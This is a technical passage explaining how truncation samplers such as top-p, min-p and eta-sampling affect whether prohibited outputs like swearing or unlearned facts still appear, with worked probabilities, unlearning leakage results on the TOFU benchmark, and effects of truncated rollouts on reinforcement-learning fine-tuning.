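To remove swearing, the sampler has to cut at least one token in every prohibited reply, across all spellings, paraphrases and places where a swear word might fit. Suppose it cuts swear words in every context but one, which the assistant reaches in one reply per ten thousand, and the swear word there keeps its probability of 0.0505. The assistant then swears in about five replies per million. Once a violation is certain, the optimal policy continues like the reference model, so the later tokens of a prohibited reply may easily pass the cutoff. Truncation therefore usually has to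 stop such a reply at or before its first unwanted token.

Truncation also gives some harmless text zero probability. Hewitt and colleagues found that for a document beginning with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-$p$ sampling at 0.95 excludes every other continuation, including the surnames of other Donalds. If the sampler discarded the full 5 percent at each step, only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent, of 100-token replies sampled from the model without truncation would contain no discarded token.

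Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) state in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that if a model gives a bad token more probability than a good one, no threshold can discard the bad token and keep the good one. For example, if an assistant is more likely to swear than to write a rare surname, a cutoff strict enough to remove the swearing will also remove the surname.

### Why samplers truncate

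Developers adopted truncation to improve the quality of text, which explains why it makes an unreliable prohibition. Hewitt and colleagues model a network's distribution as a mixture,

$$\pi=\lambda\,P^*+(1-\lambda)\,Q,$$

where $P^*$ is the true distribution of the next word, $Q$ is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. The uniform part is a hedge that training encourages. A network that gave zero probability to a word that then occurred in its training text would incur an infinite loss, so it spreads a little probability over everything. This costs little in training, but in generation one absurd word can derail what follows. Truncation, on their account, tries to undo the smoothing by recovering the set of words that $P^*$ allows.

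The paper's assumptions limit the probability of a word that $P^*$ rules out. If $\lambda$ is at least 0.8 and $Q$ is exactly uniform over 50,000 words, the limit is $0.2/50{,}000$, or four in a million. By that standard, top-$p$ at 0.95 discards far too much, since it can remove words with probabilities of several percent.

Finlayson and colleagues derive a threshold for excluding impossible tokens. Suppose the model never underestimates the log probability of a possible token by more than $\delta$. If some token is truly impossible, the true probabilities of all the others add up to one, so the model must give them at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total, leaving at most $1-e^{-\delta}$ for the impossible token. A sampler that discards every token at or below this probability therefore never draws an impossible one. With $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is 0.049. Any such threshold also discards possible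 tokens that are rare. The guarantee depends on a bound for $\delta$, and if the model badly underestimates some tokens, the threshold rises towards 1 and little but greedy decoding remains.

Neither account gives a reason to expect truncation to remove swearing. People swear in the text that models learn from, so a swear word usually belongs to the true distribution, and an ideal sampler of this kind would keep it. The method that Hewitt and colleagues propose, $\eta$-sampling, is a better sampler for prose but a weaker filter for prohibited words. It discards a word only if its probability is below both a small constant, about 0.0009, and a limit that depends on how spread out the distribution is. In the context with probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the cutoff is 0.0009, so $\eta$-sampling would keep the swear word that top-$p$ and min-$p$ both removed.

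The gains in quality can be large at high temperatures. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues with Mistral 7B at a temperature of 1.5, min-$p$ solved 18.4 percent of the school math problems in GSM8K, top-$p$ solved 0.7 percent, and sampling without truncation solved none. At a temperature of 0.7, top-$p$ did slightly better than min-$p$, solving 36.1 percent compared with 35.2 percent. More recent methods make the cutoff more flexible. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) lets the number of tokens kept vary with the model's uncertainty, the reward for the task, the stage of training and the computing budget. This flexibility may well improve answers, but it makes it harder to state in advance which outputs are impossible.

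### Leakage under different samplers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how much sampler settings affect outputs that training was meant to suppress. They studied unlearning, which means training a model to forget part of what it has learned. One of their benchmarks, TOFU, contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, was first trained on all 200 authors, then trained to forget 20 and retain the other 180.

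The researchers drew 200 answers to each question about the forgotten authors, with temperatures and values of $p$ ranging from 0 to 1. Another model judged whether an answer implied the correct one and scored it 1 or 0. The measure leak@$k$ is the expected highest score among $k$ answers, so with these scores it is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers leaks. If $c$ of the $n=200$ answers to a question leaked, they estimated it as

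$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and averaged over questions. A question that leaked only once in 200 answers counts for 0.005 at $k=1$ and for 0.64 at $k=128$.

With $p=0.2$, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant as $k$ grew, even at a temperature of 1. This is mostly because top-$p$ sampling keeps only the leading token whenever its probability is at least 0.2, so all 128 answers may be almost the same as the greedy one. Leakage can still be above zero, because if the greedy answer reveals the secret, nearly every other answer does too.

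With $p=1$, sampling more answers produced more leaks, even at a temperature of 0.2. One model, asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv, gave no correct answer in 128 attempts at $p=0.2$ but produced the correct name at $p=1$.

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=8$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
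| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

If every question had leaked at NPO's average rate of 0.206, each would almost certainly have leaked at least once in 128 attempts. The actual figure was 0.745, which implies that the leaks were concentrated in some questions. Similarly, a few risky prompts can account for most of a deployed assistant's violations.

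The retrained model in the last row is the baseline for the others. It never saw the 20 authors, yet it scored 0.169 on one attempt and 0.622 on 128, presumably because it was guessing or the judging model was too lenient. NPO's 0.745 is 0.123 above that 128-attempt baseline, a much smaller failure than the raw score suggests, and BLUR-NPO scored below the retrained model.

With RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, the model gives correct answers so much less often than an ignorant model would that it must be avoiding them. This is strange as a form of forgetting, but it is what a developer wants when prohibiting an output. RULE repeatedly samples the model during training, finds the answers that leak, and adds them to the set to suppress, so it covers paraphrases that a fixed list would miss. Some leakage still remains, with a score of 0.041 at $k=128$.

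These models were not fine-tuned with KL regularization against a penalty, so their scores do not test the formula for $\pi^*$. The scores are better evidence about samplers, because truncation acts on the final probabilities however the model was trained. The effect also varies by task. On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC news articles, leakage rose with temperature even at a low $p$, although $p$ still affected leakage more than temperature did.

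### Truncation during training

Training programs can also truncate sampling. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) suspected that large vocabularies made reinforcement learning unstable. Their algorithm, natural language policy optimization (NLPO), is a version of PPO that keeps a periodically updated copy of the policy. At each step of a rollout, NLPO gives zero probability to every token outside the copy's top-$p$ set. In their experiments, NLPO was more stable than PPO.

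*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a large open model, gives a more recent reason for truncated sampling. It keeps extremely improbable tokens out of rollouts, where they would otherwise become optimization targets.

Truncated sampling can stop a penalty from suppressing an output, because the penalty acts through rollouts and a token that the sampler discards never appears in one. Suppose a single token decides whether the reply to the parcel message contains a swear word, and the swear word has probability 0.01 and a permitted token 0.99. Top-$p$ at 0.95 discards the swear word from the first rollout onwards. Every sampled reply is clean, so the model learns nothing about swearing from this message. The probability of swearing stays at 0.01, about 22,000 times the optimal probability for a penalty of 1. If the deployed program uses the same truncation, nobody will notice. If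 it samples from the full distribution, one reply in a hundred will contain a swear word, the same rate as before training.

In the earlier example with two opening tokens, the swear word starts at a probability of 0.2, so the sampler sometimes produces it and it gets penalized. Once its probability falls to 0.05, the sampler discards it, so it is no longer penalized. With a penalty of 1, training on full rollouts would push the probability toward about $1.1\times10^{-5}$, but training on truncated rollouts stalls near 0.05 unless the model generalizes from other messages.

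### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Truncated rollouts cause a second problem in calculating each update. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates and use importance sampling to correct for changes in the policy. They weight each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, so the generating policy must be able to produce every token the current policy can.

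Truncation makes the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's. If a context gives three tokens probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, and truncation discards the third, the sampler draws the first with probability $0.94/0.99$, while a trainer that uses the full softmax computes 0.94. The ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is therefore 0.99 before any update. The discarded token is a worse case because its ratio would have a denominator of zero. It can't appear in the samples, so reweighting them can't provide information about it.

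*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies. The simpler is to turn truncation off during rollouts, as its own experiments do. The other is to record which tokens the sampler kept and apply the same restriction in the trainer, whose probabilities become

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mathbf{1}[a\in S]\,e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b\in S}e^{z_b}}.$$

*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the second remedy, which it calls Keep Sampling Mask, and reports that combining it with top-$p$ helped the model stay in one language during training. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate computers, adds that the trainer has to reuse the recorded set of tokens rather than compute a new one from the current logits, because the policy has changed since the rollout and might now keep different tokens.

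The recorded mask makes the two programs consistent, but it also further limits how training can affect discarded tokens. With the full softmax, the logit of an unsampled swear word still receives a small gradient proportional to the word's probability. If the word was discarded, the mask sets that probability to zero, so the gradient is also zero and the logit can change only through weights the word shares with other tokens.

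Truncated sampling can also affect the KL term. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a form of distillation in which a student model generates text with top-$p$ at 0.99 and learns to match a teacher's probabilities. A KL estimate that uses only the sampled tokens would never compare the two models on the discarded ones, so the developers compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary. In the two-token example, a full-vocabulary KL term against the reference model would start to pull the swear word's probability back towards 0.2 once it had fallen below 0.05, until the sampler produced the word again and the penalty returned.

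*Beam Model Technical Report* warns against truncating the teacher because that could make the divergence infinite. Truncating the reference model would cause the same problem in KL-regularized fine-tuning. The optimal policy would give every discarded token zero probability, even if the token had no penalty. Softmax policies give every token nonzero probability, so they would all score minus infinity, as they would under an infinite penalty.

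Some forms of truncation interfere less with a penalty. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds min-$p$ into the objective, so that training maximizes the average reward of the truncated policy. The paper addresses the numerical mismatch between the programs that generate text and those that train the model. It shows that if each logit is off by at most $\epsilon$, a token's log probability can be off by about $2\epsilon(1-\pi(a))$. This possible error is largest for rare tokens and close to zero for nearly certain ones. The paper notes that truncation keeps training away from these unreliable tokens, while a KL penalty, as a soft constraint, does not.

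Under this objective, a policy that gives swearing any probability below the cutoff earns the same reward as one that never swears, because the sampler cannot produce the word. But Li and colleagues' example threshold is only $e^{-13}$, or about $2.3\times10^{-6}$ of the leading token's probability. If a single token determined whether the parcel reply swore, and there was only one permitted alternative, the penalty would keep reducing the probability of swearing until it reached about $2.3\times10^{-6}$. This is about five times the optimum of $4.6\times10^{-7}$, whereas top-$p$ at 0.95 would have left the probability at 0.01.
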